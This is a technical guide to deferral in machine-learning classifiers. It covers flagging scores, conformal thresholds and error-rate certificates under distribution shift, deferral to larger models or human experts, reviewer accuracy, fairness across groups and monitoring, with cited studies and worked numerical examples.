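For ordinary hard cases, MSP is the score to try first. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) also describes it as a strong baseline that more elaborate scores rarely beat at finding errors. MSP needs enough numerical precision to rank probabilities very close to 1 correctly. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raised a vision transformer's failure AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 85.9% to 94.9%. The switch takes almost no extra resources and gives a larger gain than most new scores do. An ensemble is also worth considering if the team has the resources to run one, mainly because it makes fewer errors in the first place.

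If inputs very different from the training data are likely, a team should add a second score with its own threshold. SITN has the best results for brain recordings, and GRAM and nearest neighbours are reasonable choices for photographs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* recommends GRAM and nearest neighbours for networks with heavily modified training, because detectors that rely on particular activation patterns often fail on such networks. The evidence for other signals is more limited. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) reports that a distance score detected changed operating conditions with an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.53 for confidence. These figures measure detection, not the gain from deferral.

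The team can set the second threshold to flag about 1% of ordinary inputs, as the researchers did for SITN. This requires no examples of unusual inputs and avoids tuning the threshold to one kind of shift when another may occur.

Near shifts are harder because the unfamiliar inputs look much like familiar ones. A second score adds little here, so it is better to work on training and on collecting labelled examples from the new setting. Those labels show whether the classifier's confidence is still lower on its errors than on its correct predictions. *ShiftGuard*, which compares confidence with feature distance, also notes that the outcome depends on both the classifier and the score, so a team has to run this check on its own classifier.

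When the training sample is biased, the best score seems to depend on the type of data. For images, confidence did better than distance when the training set lacked some subclasses or sources. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, the vision transformer's AURC on tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital was 62.5 with MSP and 95.1 with the Mahalanobis distance. On wildlife photographs from new locations, it was 70.6 with MSP and 170 with the Mahalanobis distance. Many images from a missing group are unusual but still easy to label, and a distance score defers those too.

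For tabular data, the census experiments with DAGnosis suggest that feature checks can find people whom a skewed sample left out, but the skew was extreme and the experiments did not test the classifier's own confidence as a flagging score. A classifier can also be confidently wrong about a group if every training example from that group had the same outcome, in which case confidence would miss errors that a feature check might catch.

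The comparisons on images therefore do not show which score to use for tabular data. A feature check can show a reviewer which value looks wrong, which none of the image scores in these studies can do. A team with labelled records from the new setting can compare both scores at the same number of flags. Counting the errors that only one score finds would also help, because two scores that find different errors are worth combining even if one is weaker on its own.

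## Choosing the threshold and certifying an error rate

A flagging score only ranks inputs, so a team still has to choose a threshold for deferring them. It can set the threshold to control the false-flag rate, the share of cases sent to reviewers, or the error rate on the cases that aren't deferred. Each choice requires different data and leaves the other two quantities free to vary.

| What the team fixes | Data it needs | What can still vary |
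|---|---|---|
| False-flag rate | consistent inputs, no class labels | errors on the kept set, workload |
| Share of cases reviewed | recent inputs, no labels | errors on the kept set |
| Error rate on the kept set | labelled inputs like those in deployment | workload |

### A limit on false flags

To limit false flags, a team can use the same calculation that sets the width of a conformal interval. Suppose it has scores for 50 consistent records, where a higher score is more suspicious, and accepts a 10% false-flag rate. The threshold's rank is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, rounded up to 46, so the system flags any record that scores above the 46th smallest of the 50. A new consistent record has a 5/51, or 9.8%, chance of being flagged.

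Software can get this rank wrong. Lalakiya (2026), in *A level is not a rank*, audited ten conformal prediction libraries and traced the problem to quantile functions, which take a level such as 0.9 instead of a rank. With 50 scores, the default in NumPy, a standard numerical package, converts 0.9 to position 45.1, which is below the 46th score, so the false-flag rate could be as high as 6/51, or 11.8%. When the calibration set was too small for the requested rate, 5 of the 14 call paths tested returned an ordinary-looking number without a warning. A team can avoid both problems by sorting the scores, selecting the threshold by rank, and checking that the rank does not exceed the number of scores.

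The 9.8% is also an average over possible calibration sets. Lalakiya calculates that 43% of calibration sets of this size would give a rate above 10%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a stricter threshold that keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen probability. To be 90% sure of staying within 10%, the team would have to use the 49th smallest score, which flags only 3.9% of consistent records on average, so it misses more inconsistent ones.

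The main advantage of this threshold is that a team can set it before it has any labels from deployment. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of language models that detect phishing, set its threshold this way, using only legitimate messages. It also points out that calibration does not break ties. If a fifth of the legitimate messages share one score, the system has to flag all of them or none.

### A review budget

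To match the number of cases reviewers can handle, a team scores a set of recent inputs and picks the threshold that would defer that percentage of them. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes this as common practice. If reviewers can take 200 cases in every 1,000, the threshold is the 80th percentile of the suspicion scores. If the share of inconsistent inputs later rises, a fixed threshold will send reviewers too many cases. A team that works in daily batches can instead defer the 20% most suspicious cases each day, but on days with more inconsistent inputs, more of them will stay in the kept set.

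The most suspicious cases are not always the best ones to review. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. In their main scenario, a review costs 1 unit, a false alarm costs 3 and a missed warm day costs 100. If the reviewer is always right, the value of a review is

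expected saving = (probability that the label is wrong) × (cost of that error) − (cost of a review)

Deferring a day labelled "safe" with a 5% chance of error saves an expected 5 − 1 = 4 units. Deferring a day labelled "too warm" with a 40% chance of error saves an expected 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 units. The "safe" day should therefore go to the reviewer first, although its label is much more likely to be right. Yu and colleagues show that deferring the cases with the largest positive savings minimises the total cost for any budget.

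This calculation needs accurate probabilities. Without a budget, the rule sends a "safe" label to review whenever the chance of error exceeds 1%, and such small risks are hard to estimate. Yu and colleagues trained a risk model on six kinds of signal, using only 1,195 records. The model ranked errors slightly better than confidence did (AUROC 0.889 compared with 0.869), but it sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for Chow's rule, and its total cost was higher (0.567 units a day compared with 0.416).

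### A maximum error rate

If we choose the loosest threshold with an error rate of at most 5% on the calibration set, the error rate on new data will often be higher than 5%. Selecting a threshold this way favours those that have few errors on that particular set by chance. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested this method on synthetic data with 200 calibration cases. The error rate on new data exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were.

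A certificate replaces the observed error rate with an upper bound on the true one. Geifman and El-Yaniv brought this idea to deep networks in 2017. *ShiftGuard* uses a simple version:

1. Fix the candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration labels. *ShiftGuard* used 21 evenly spaced quantiles of each flagging score, computed on separate images.
2. For each candidate, count the calibration cases that the system would keep (*m*) and the errors among them (*k*).
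3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson upper bound *U*. This is the error rate at which a sample of *m* cases would contain *k* or fewer errors with a small probability δ′:

   Σ (*m* choose *j*) · *U*^*j* · (1 − *U*)^(*m*−*j*) = δ′, summed from *j* = 0 to *k*

4. Correct for the number of rules tried. If the team accepts a total failure probability of δ, each rule gets δ′ = δ / (number of rules), the same Bonferroni correction that DAGnosis applies across features.
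5. Among the rules whose bound is no higher than the target, take the one that keeps the most cases. If there is none, defer everything.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, no rule's true error rate exceeds its bound. The team can therefore pick any qualifying rule after seeing all the bounds.

The correction makes small calibration sets much less useful. If the kept cases include no errors at all, the bound is

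*U* = 1 − δ′^(1/*m*)

Certifying a 5% error target at 95% confidence takes 59 error-free cases if a single rule is fixed in advance, and 118 if a team tries 21 thresholds. *ShiftGuard* needed 171 because it compared 315 rules, from five scores at 21 thresholds and three calibration sizes. A team that has already settled on one score can therefore certify a target with less data.

The choice of bound also affects how many calibration cases are needed. Hoeffding's inequality, a common alternative to the Clopper–Pearson bound, is easier to compute but much looser when errors are rare. In Zhou and Wang's setting, with 200 candidate thresholds and 90% confidence, certifying a 5% error rate takes 1,520 error-free cases with Hoeffding's inequality and 149 with the Clopper–Pearson bound. With 200 calibration cases, Hoeffding's inequality could not certify that rate even if the classifier made no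 errors.

Geifman and El-Yaniv reduced the correction by using a binary search, which tries only about 13 thresholds on a calibration set of 5,000 images. On CIFAR-10, they certified a 1% error rate with 99.9% confidence, and the network answered 79% of the test images. On CIFAR-100, where the network was much less accurate, it answered only 21% with a 2% target.

A bound cannot make up for a poor flagging score. Zhou and Wang also tested scores for detecting faulty machines by sound, and none of these scores had an AUROC above 0.65. The certified rules deferred almost everything, even at a 20% error target.

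### One classifier, five scores

*ShiftGuard* trained a network on CIFAR-10 that labelled 92.92% of the test images correctly, then certified rules for it with up to 1,000 calibration images. With entropy as the flagging score and a 5% target, the chosen rule kept 846 calibration images, including 15 errors. Three different error rates describe this rule:

- The target is 5%, which the team chose.
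- The upper bound is 4.03%, computed from the 15 errors. It is below the target, so the rule qualifies.
- The observed error rate is 2.05%, from 174 errors among the 8,482 test images that the rule kept. Coverage was 84.82%.

The observed rate is only a check on one sample and does not certify the error rate. It is well below the bound because the bound has to allow for chance variation in any of the 315 rules. If the team had tested only this rule, the bound would have been about 2.7%.

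The next table shows test coverage at the 5% target. "None" means that no rule qualified, so the system would defer every image.

| Flagging score | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.79% | 80.36% | 84.80% |
| Entropy | 70.84% | 80.56% | 84.82% |
| MSP and entropy | 70.84% | 80.55% | 84.79% |
| Distance to the predicted class's centroid | none | none | 61.96% |
| MSP, entropy and distance | none | 67.67% | 80.61% |

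With 250 images, the confidence scores barely qualified. The MSP rule kept 178 calibration images, all classified correctly, which gives an error bound of 4.80%. A single error would have raised the bound to about 6.1%.

Adding distance to the two confidence scores lowered the failure AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881, and resampling the test images suggests that the drop isn't due to chance in which images were chosen. Most of the harm was among the labels ranked as most reliable. At 50% coverage, the accepted labels included 8 errors when ranked by entropy and 34 when ranked by the three-score combination. At 90% coverage, the counts were nearly equal, at 281 and 286.

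*ShiftGuard* suggests a possible reason but does not test it. Most correct labels have an MSP very close to 1, so small differences in distance can reorder them. The logistic regression that combined the scores was also fitted to predict error probabilities, not to rank the most confident labels well.

The experiment used one dataset and one training run, so the tiny differences between MSP and entropy are not meaningful. Its simple distance score ignored correlations between features, and a better score might have helped. *ShiftGuard* did not test shifted images. Distance is supposed to help most with unfamiliar inputs, so this result is mainly evidence against adding it for ordinary ones.

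### Other guarantees

A low overall error rate can hide a high one in a rare class. Suppose a system keeps its predictions for 1,000 cancer patients, 60 of whom die. If its only mistakes are missing 30 of those deaths, its overall error rate is 3%, but its error rate among the patients who die is 50%. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) certifies a separate error limit for each of two classes. Its guarantee still holds if the classes become more or less common, as long as the features within each class keep the same distribution.

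Other methods control the average error over many possible calibration sets. This is a weaker guarantee than 95% confidence that the error limit holds for the threshold chosen from the set a team actually has. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) controls the average error without a grid of candidate thresholds, and also handles errors of different sizes, such as a poor estimate of a patient's length of stay. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) uses the loosest threshold that meets the limit on the calibration data. Its bound on the average error depends on how much that threshold moves when the data change slightly.

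### When the mix of inputs changes

All these certificates require that deployed inputs resemble the calibration set. This requirement can fail if the share of inconsistent inputs grows after the team sets the threshold.

In an invented example, a team calibrates on 2,000 records, 5% of which are inconsistent. Its rule keeps 90% of the consistent records, with a 2% error rate, and 60% of the inconsistent ones, with a 30% error rate. The inconsistent share later rises to 30%.

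| | Calibration | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent records kept (errors) | 1,710 (34) | 1,260 (25) |
| Inconsistent records kept (errors) | 60 (18) | 360 (108) |
| Coverage | 88.5% | 81.0% |
| Error rate on the kept set | 2.9% | 8.2% |

With 21 candidate thresholds, the upper bound on the error rate from the calibration set is about 4.3%, so the rule is validly certified for a 5% limit. The error rate is later 8.2%, although the classifier is just as accurate as before on each kind of record. The error rate exceeds 5% once more than about 15% of the records are inconsistent. Coverage falls by only 7.5 points, which might not alarm a team.

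Zhou and Wang measured this kind of failure. They created six synthetic groups with different error rates and scores, calibrated on three and tested on the other three. With a 10% target, the Clopper–Pearson rule exceeded the target in 27% of trials, although its guarantee allows this in at most 10%. When they mixed all six groups into both the calibration and test sets, the rule never exceeded the target, so the change of groups caused the failures, not a flaw in the bound.

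They found the same pattern in a detector of AI-generated images. In each trial, they calibrated it on images from four generators and tested it on images from three others, with a target error rate of 20%. Whether the error rate exceeded the target depended almost entirely on which generators were in the test set. It did in every trial that included all three of the hardest generators, and in none that included fewer than two.

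One precaution is to compute a threshold for each known group and use the strictest. In the synthetic test with a 10% target, this cut failures from 27% of trials to 1%, but it cut coverage from 62% to 2%. Each group had few calibration cases, and the hardest group determined the threshold. This method also gives no guarantee for a group the team has never seen.

### Supply-chain predictions during the pandemic

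Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied a real shift in a company's supply-chain records, using eight prediction tasks such as choosing the payment terms for an order. Lee trained gradient-boosted trees, which add many small decision trees together, on records from before February 2020. Lee then used records from February to July 2020 for calibration and a first check, and later records for testing. Each prediction was a set of labels that should contain the true one 90% of the time. This 90% guarantee is the interval guarantee applied to labels, so it too can fail under a shift.

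For six of the eight tasks, the table shows how often the sets contained the true label, averaged over 50 training runs. The last column gives the top feature's share of total importance in the model.

| Task | Number of labels | February–July 2020 | After July 2020 | Top feature's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 54% |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 51% |
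| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 47% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 49% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 24% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 43% |

The three worst tasks failed even though the calibration data already came from the first months of the pandemic. Across all eight tasks, the drops ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 points. In a similar test on 2018 and 2019 data, no drop exceeded 2 points, so the ordinary passage of time probably does not explain the failures.

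Standard shift detectors found a shift in all eight tasks, but the strength of their signal was almost unrelated to the damage, so they would not have shown the company which models to stop using. Confidence was misleading on the three tasks that failed most, because the models became more confident as they failed. A system that deferred low-confidence labels would probably have kept more of the wrong ones than before.

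Lee proposes the top feature's share of total importance as a warning sign that a team can compute before deployment. In the models for shipping conditions and sales group, the top feature was the sales document number, and hardly any of its training values appeared again in the test data. Across 16 tasks from several fields, the rank correlation between the top feature's share and the size of the performance drop was 0.85. But the sales office model also relied heavily on one feature and did not fail, and the correlation was much weaker for random forests and neural networks. A high share is a reason to examine a model closely, but it is too uncertain to be the only basis for deciding whether to deploy it.

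### Recalibrating on recent labels

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels and calibrate again. Lee tested a method that enlarges the label sets after misses and shrinks them after successes. It recovered 48 to 72 points on the three worst tasks, but for sales group the sets grew to include 74% to 89% of the 459 labels, too many for a company to act on. The equivalent in a deferral system would be to send nearly every case to a person.

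Retraining the model every quarter helped less. It recovered 19 points for shipping conditions and 16 for payment terms, but only 2 for sales group. These figures come from a single training run, and after correction for the number of tasks tested, even the largest gain could be due to chance.

New labels support a certificate only if they come from a random sample. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws cases uniformly from a recent window, gets their labels, and computes an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound exceeds the target, the system hands cases to people until the team has fixed the problem. In a deferral system, reviewers label only the flagged cases, and those labels are little evidence of how often the classifier is wrong on the rest. The team therefore also has to check a random sample of the cases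 the classifier labeled on its own.

Suppose the team checks 200 such labels. With 4 errors, the 95% upper bound is about 4.5%, so the system can keep running with a 5% target. At the 8.2% error rate in the invented example, there would be about 16 errors and a bound of about 12%. Repeated checks need a somewhat wider bound because each one is another chance for a false pass. Lamaakal and colleagues use a bound that stays valid however often the team checks. Even that bound describes only the recent window, so if the mix changes, the certificate will be out of date until new labels arrive.

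Some systems receive only a signal that an answer was right or wrong, such as a user's thumbs up or down, instead of full labels. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) adjusts the abstention rule after each signal to hold the selective risk near a target.

### Weighting the old calibration set

If new labels are unavailable, a team can reweight the old ones to match the new inputs. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) defines the weight of an input as

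*w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)

where *p* is the distribution of the calibration inputs and *q* is that of the new ones. In the invented example, inconsistent records rise from 5% to 30% of the stream, so each gets a weight of 6. Consistent records fall from 95% to 70% and get a weight of 0.74. The weighted error rate on the kept calibration records is then

(0.74 × 34 + 6 × 18) / (0.74 × 1,710 + 6 × 60) = 8.2%

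This is the later error rate, found without new labels, but it depends heavily on 18 errors among 60 inconsistent records. Allowing for chance in that group alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 11%. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes more generally that large weights may require larger calibration sets. It also notes that the guarantee for known weights does not automatically hold for estimated weights, which teams usually have.

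Weighting also requires that the probability of each label given the features stays the same, so it would not have helped with the coughs whose meaning changed in the pandemic. And it can't correct for a kind of input that never appeared in the calibration set, because there are no examples of it to weight.

### A separate gate for shifted inputs

A gate defers unfamiliar inputs before the confidence threshold applies, so that the remaining inputs look more like the calibration set. Suppose a feature check flags 80% of the inconsistent records and 10% of the consistent ones, independently of the classifier's confidence. In the later stream of 2,000 records, the system would keep 1,206 and make about 44 errors on them. The error rate would be 3.7%, back below the 5% limit, but coverage would fall from 81% to 60%.

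With a false-flag limit, the gate works from the first day. The team should fix the gate before counting accepted cases and errors on the calibration records that pass it, so the certificate describes the whole system. The certificate still does not cover the new mix. The 3.7% depends on the gate catching 80% of the inconsistent records, and thresholds tuned to one kind of unfamiliar input often work poorly on another.

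In Yu and colleagues' river study, the gate flagged any day whose features were farther from the training data than those of 95% of the training days. When applied to ten other river stations, it flagged every day. Reviewing every day was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations if reviewers were perfect and had unlimited time. If their time was limited, they could not use the flags to decide which days to review first.

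## What to do with deferred cases and how to monitor the system

A deferred case can go to a second model, to a person, or back to whoever recorded the data for another measurement. Each option helps only if it does better than the classifier on the cases it receives, most of which are hard.

### Passing a case to a second model

Some teams pair a small, cheap model with a larger one that runs only on deferred cases. Engineers call this a cascade. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best rule for such a pair. If a wrong label costs 1 and running the large model costs *c*, the system should defer an input *x* whenever

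P(large model is right | *x*) − P(small model is right | *x*) > *c*

A confidence threshold uses only the small model's part of this difference. The table compares the two rules on four invented cases, with a confidence threshold of 70% and *c* = 0.05.

| Case | Small model right | Large model right | Confidence rule | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare type that the large model knows well | 60% | 95% | defer | defer |
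| Ambiguous record | 55% | 55% | defer | keep |
| Type that the large model handles badly | 50% | 30% | defer | keep |
| Fairly easy record | 85% | 99% | keep | defer |

If the large model is equally accurate on every input, both rules rank the inputs in the same order. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that plain confidence is highly competitive in many ordinary tasks. It can do much worse when the large model is a specialist, when many labels are noisy, or when the data have shifted so that the small model's confidence is misleading. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a study of confidence in medical models, cites Fanconi and van der Schaar's finding that cascading on the same confidence signal did not improve cost-efficiency on medical questions.

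The system can't measure how well the large model will do on a case without running it, so Jitkrittum and colleagues run both models on labelled cases and train another small model to predict the difference between them. A larger model trained on the same table may be no better on inconsistent samples, because it lacks the same records. A model that is trained on other data or receives extra columns has a better chance of classifying them correctly.

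### Learning whom to defer to

The same reasoning applies to a human expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use the learned-deferral loss from the retinal-image study, with the expert's record in place of the fixed number β:

loss = −ln *p*(correct label) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] · ln *p*(defer)

Suppose the best label for an input has a 70% chance of being right and the expert has a 90% chance. Under ideal training, the network gives that label a probability of 0.7/1.9, or 37%, and "defer" a probability of 0.9/1.9, or 47%, so it defers. In general, it defers when the expert is more likely to be right than the best label.

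Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together so that the classifier can specialize in cases the expert handles badly. In their example, the expert is perfect on a majority group, and the classifier can only draw a straight line between two labels. A line fitted to everyone would separate the labels badly in both groups, so joint training fits the line to the minority group and sends the majority to the expert. However, this classifier would be a poor substitute on the majority if the expert were ill or overloaded.

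The method also needs the expert's own answer for every training example, so adding an expert requires collecting new answers and training again. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) avoid this training in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* by wrapping an existing classifier in a conformal predictor, which returns a set of plausible labels. If the set has one label, the system accepts it, and if it has several, the system sends the case to the expert who is best at telling those labels apart.

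Suppose the set for a photograph of a skin lesion contains "melanoma" and "harmless mole". In past cases of these two kinds, Dr A confused them in 8 of 40 and Dr B in 2 of 40. The system chooses Dr B, even if Dr A is more accurate over all types of lesion. Bary and colleagues call an expert's accuracy within such a pair or larger set of labels *segregativity*. They compute it only from past cases where both the true label and the expert's answer are in the set, so an expert who often gives melanomas a label outside the set isn't penalized for it.

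The table shows their results with one of three networks. CIFAR10-H contains ordinary photographs with labels from many people. The skin dataset had no individual experts, so the researchers simulated nine.

| Method | Photographs: accuracy | Deferred | Skin lesions: accuracy | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 91.7% | 0% | 81.2% | 0% |
| Best single expert | 98.9% | 100% | 80.6% | 100% |
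| Best learned method | 99.6% | 100% | 89.2% | 15% |
| Conformal sets and segregativity | 99.2% | 49% | 89.6% | 39% |

On photographs, the method came close to the best learned method while halving the experts' work. On skin lesions, it was about as accurate but deferred more than twice as many cases, partly because the learned method had also improved the classifier. The main saving is in labels, since each expert labelled 1,500 photographs instead of 50,000. Bary and colleagues estimate that learned deferral needs at least 17,196 labels per expert to reliably do better, which gives their headline saving of 91.3%. For the version of learned deferral that starts from a trained classifier, the threshold is 11,407 labels and the saving is 87%.

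The labels that the system accepts can be wrong more often than the error rate in the interval guarantee. Suppose the sets miss the true label 5% of the time, and the system accepts the half of them that contain a single label. If all the misses fall in that half, 10% of the accepted labels are wrong. The method also assumes that an expert is equally accurate on all cases of a class, but a doctor who does well on clear photographs of melanoma may do badly on the unusual ones that the system defers.

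### How accurate people are on deferred cases

Inputs that confuse a classifier often confuse people too. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) showed 198 people 80 photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether each contained an animal. A model had deferred on every photograph, and the researchers chose the set so that the model's best guess was right on exactly half.

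People who saw no message about the model were right 58.4% of the time. On the wider dataset, individual volunteers agreed with the consensus on about 96% of photographs. The participants had less practice than those volunteers, but their photographs were also much harder. People without access to the model were right 66.3% of the time on photographs it got right and 50.5% of the time, about chance, on those it got wrong.

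In the full test set, the model's guess was right on 57.7% of the deferred photographs. With that mix of correct and incorrect guesses, the participants would be right on about 60%. This is barely above the break-even accuracy for a reviewer, so deferring to them would have improved the system very little.

What people see alongside a case also affects their accuracy. It rose to 61.9% when they saw a note that the model had deferred, perhaps because they concentrated harder. Showing the model's guess lowered accuracy on average. When the guess was wrong and people saw it without a note about deferral, they classified only 41.9% of photographs correctly.

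*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found that a note about deferral can also do harm. The researchers asked 259 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants how they would treat patients with acute breathing failure, using cases based on real patients. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these, and a model gave a score for each condition. For one group of clinicians, the researchers hid all the wrong scores and a few correct ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the conditions whose scores the system would hide.

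| | No model | Scores shown, mostly wrong | Scores hidden, with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong scores brought unneeded treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still missed more treatments than they did without a model. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not. All the clinicians worked without the model first, so fatigue or case order may explain part of the difference.

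Clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Neither problem arises in the wildlife task, which had only one question per photograph. The rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher than without the model among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points higher among those who had, but the two groups also differed in age and profession.

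A team has to measure its reviewers' accuracy with the real screen and message, because an estimate from old records is reliable only if people work the same way when they know a model has deferred. For tasks with several questions per case, the screen could require an explicit answer to each deferred question, though Jabbour and colleagues did not test this.

Training may also help. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, had crowd workers practise on selected questions, see where a model was right and wrong, and write down a lesson from each. About half correctly worked out where the model tended to fail, and their performance improved. This is only indirect evidence about deferred cases, because people in the study decided for themselves when to rely on the model.

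### When flags outnumber reviewers

Suppose a system receives 10,000 cases a day and flags 8% of them for review. Eight reviewers can each handle 100 cases a day, which is just enough for the 800 flagged cases. The classifier mislabels 4% of the unflagged cases and would mislabel 30% of the flagged ones, while the reviewers get 10% of the flagged ones wrong. On an ordinary day, the system makes 368 errors on unflagged cases and 80 on flagged ones, for a total of 448.

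In this invented example, a new customer or a faulty instrument then doubles the flag rate to 16%. Reviewers have to work twice as fast and get 25% of their cases wrong, while the other error rates stay the same.

| Response to 1,600 flags | Errors that day | Cases left waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Queue the extra 800 | 416 so far | 800 |
| Let the classifier answer the extra 800 | 656 | 0 |
| Have the eight reviewers do all 1,600 | 736 | 0 |
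| Bring in eight more reviewers | 496 | 0 |

Rushing through all the flagged cases is the worst choice here, because the reviewers then make 400 errors. Reviewing half of the cases carefully and using the classifier's labels for the other half gives 320. The effect of speed on reviewers' accuracy will differ between tasks, and a team should measure it before there are too many flagged cases to review carefully.

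A queue causes errors later, so it looks harmless at first. After five days it holds 4,000 cases. If the flag rate then returns to 8%, the reviewers have no spare time to clear the backlog, so until someone adds capacity, every new case waits five days. A queue suits a short surge in work that can wait, such as sorting wildlife photographs, but not urgent decisions, such as those about a patient who is struggling to breathe.

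If the classifier has to answer some of the flagged cases, reviewers should start with those where a review saves the most, as in the river study. The team should also check what is causing the extra flags. If most of them come from one laboratory that has started to report a blood test in different units, converting the units removes those flags without any reviews.

Deferral can also save reviewers a lot of time. Bondi and colleagues describe a conservation project that collects about 109,000 photographs a month. If the classifier deferred 1% of them, people would need about 3 hours to review those, compared with up to 302 hours to check every photograph.

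### From a flag to a correction or new data

A method that identifies the suspicious feature helps the reviewer decide what to check first. In the small test with one corrupted feature out of four, DAGnosis flagged an average of 1.05 features per inconsistent record, while Data-SUITE flagged nearly all four.

Huynh and colleagues show how an analyst might use this in the case of a machine operator from Peru whose income the classifier got wrong. The analyst has to check the operator's native country against only the six columns that predict it, and finds that it conflicts with her occupation.

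The next step depends on whether the entry is true. If somebody chose "Peru" from a list by mistake, the reviewer corrects it and runs the classifier again. But this woman may really be from Peru, in which case the record is right and the training data are incomplete. An automatic cleaning tool might replace "Peru" with the predicted country, which would remove the flag but probably leave the wrong income label in place.

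If the entry is true, the remedy is to collect more records like hers. But the flag identifies only part of what is missing, because all the women in this training set had high incomes. Adding more high-earning women from Peru would make her country look ordinary, while the classifier would still overestimate the incomes of women like her. The analyst also has to find the true labels for some of the flagged women and compare outcomes. Those labels would show that nearly all the errors go in the same direction.

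Reviewers should record whether each flagged value is wrong, correct but rare, or not unusual. If most flagged values in one column are typing errors, the team can fix the form. If most are correct values from one group, the team can collect more data from that group.

### Deferral and fairness

On the Adult data, the system flagged mostly women because Huynh and colleagues had built the split that way. Real datasets can have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a tenth of the 10,000 daily cases come from a poorly represented group, and the system flags 40% of them but only 4.4% of everyone else. Each group accounts for about 400 of the 800 flags. The overall flag rate is 8%, but people in the small group are about nine times as likely to wait for a review.

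People usually defend deferring one group more often by saying that its members would otherwise receive worse predictions. That is a good reason if the reviewer is more accurate than the classifier on that group and the wait does little harm, but neither is guaranteed. If clinicians miss more treatments when a model defers, a group with more deferrals will also have more missed treatments.

Deferring too few cases from a group can be just as harmful. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested deferring the least confident predictions on five datasets of images and text. Average accuracy rose on all five, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less than the others or lost accuracy. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, deferring half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95%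 for the next worst. On CelebA, photographs of faces labelled by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as the system deferred more.

This happens when the classifier relies on a shortcut that fails for one group. Many patients with fluid around the lungs already have a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, often with high confidence, and these patients may not have been treated yet.

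Jones and colleagues analyse this with the margin, which equals the classifier's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. The system defers every case whose margin is between −τ and τ. The table uses τ = 1 and shows three invented groups whose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average margin | Accuracy without deferral | Accuracy on kept cases | Coverage |
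|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 62% | 71% | 34% |
| −0.2 | 42% | 35% | 33% |

Deferral removes the cases with margins near zero. This leaves a larger share of correct labels when most of a group's margins are positive, but a larger share of confident errors when most are negative. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions that includes the normal, a group's accuracy without deferral determines whether deferral helps or harms that group.

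Their remedy is to train the classifier to be about equally accurate on every group, which requires knowing each person's group during training. With such classifiers, deferral improved accuracy for all the groups. A feature check might also help, because it does not use the classifier's confidence, but it would probably flag more of the group's cases.

For each group, a team should report coverage, accuracy on the kept cases, reviewer accuracy and waiting time. In the third group in the table, 65% of the labels the system gives are wrong, even though it defers two-thirds of the cases. Coverage alone would make this group look well protected, because it reflects only how many cases the system defers.

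### Watching the flag rate and the kept cases

The number of flags is the easiest thing to monitor. With 10,000 independent cases a day and a flag rate of 8%, the daily count would fall between about 750 and 850 on most days by chance alone. A count of 650 or 900 is therefore worth investigating. Fewer flags can mean that the cases have become easier, or that the classifier has become more confident while failing, as in the supply-chain study.

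Flag counts cannot replace random audits of the kept cases. Auditing 200 cases a day would add a quarter to the workload of a team that does 800 reviews a day, so the team should plan for it from the start. Otherwise, the team will skip the audits in busy weeks, when they matter most.

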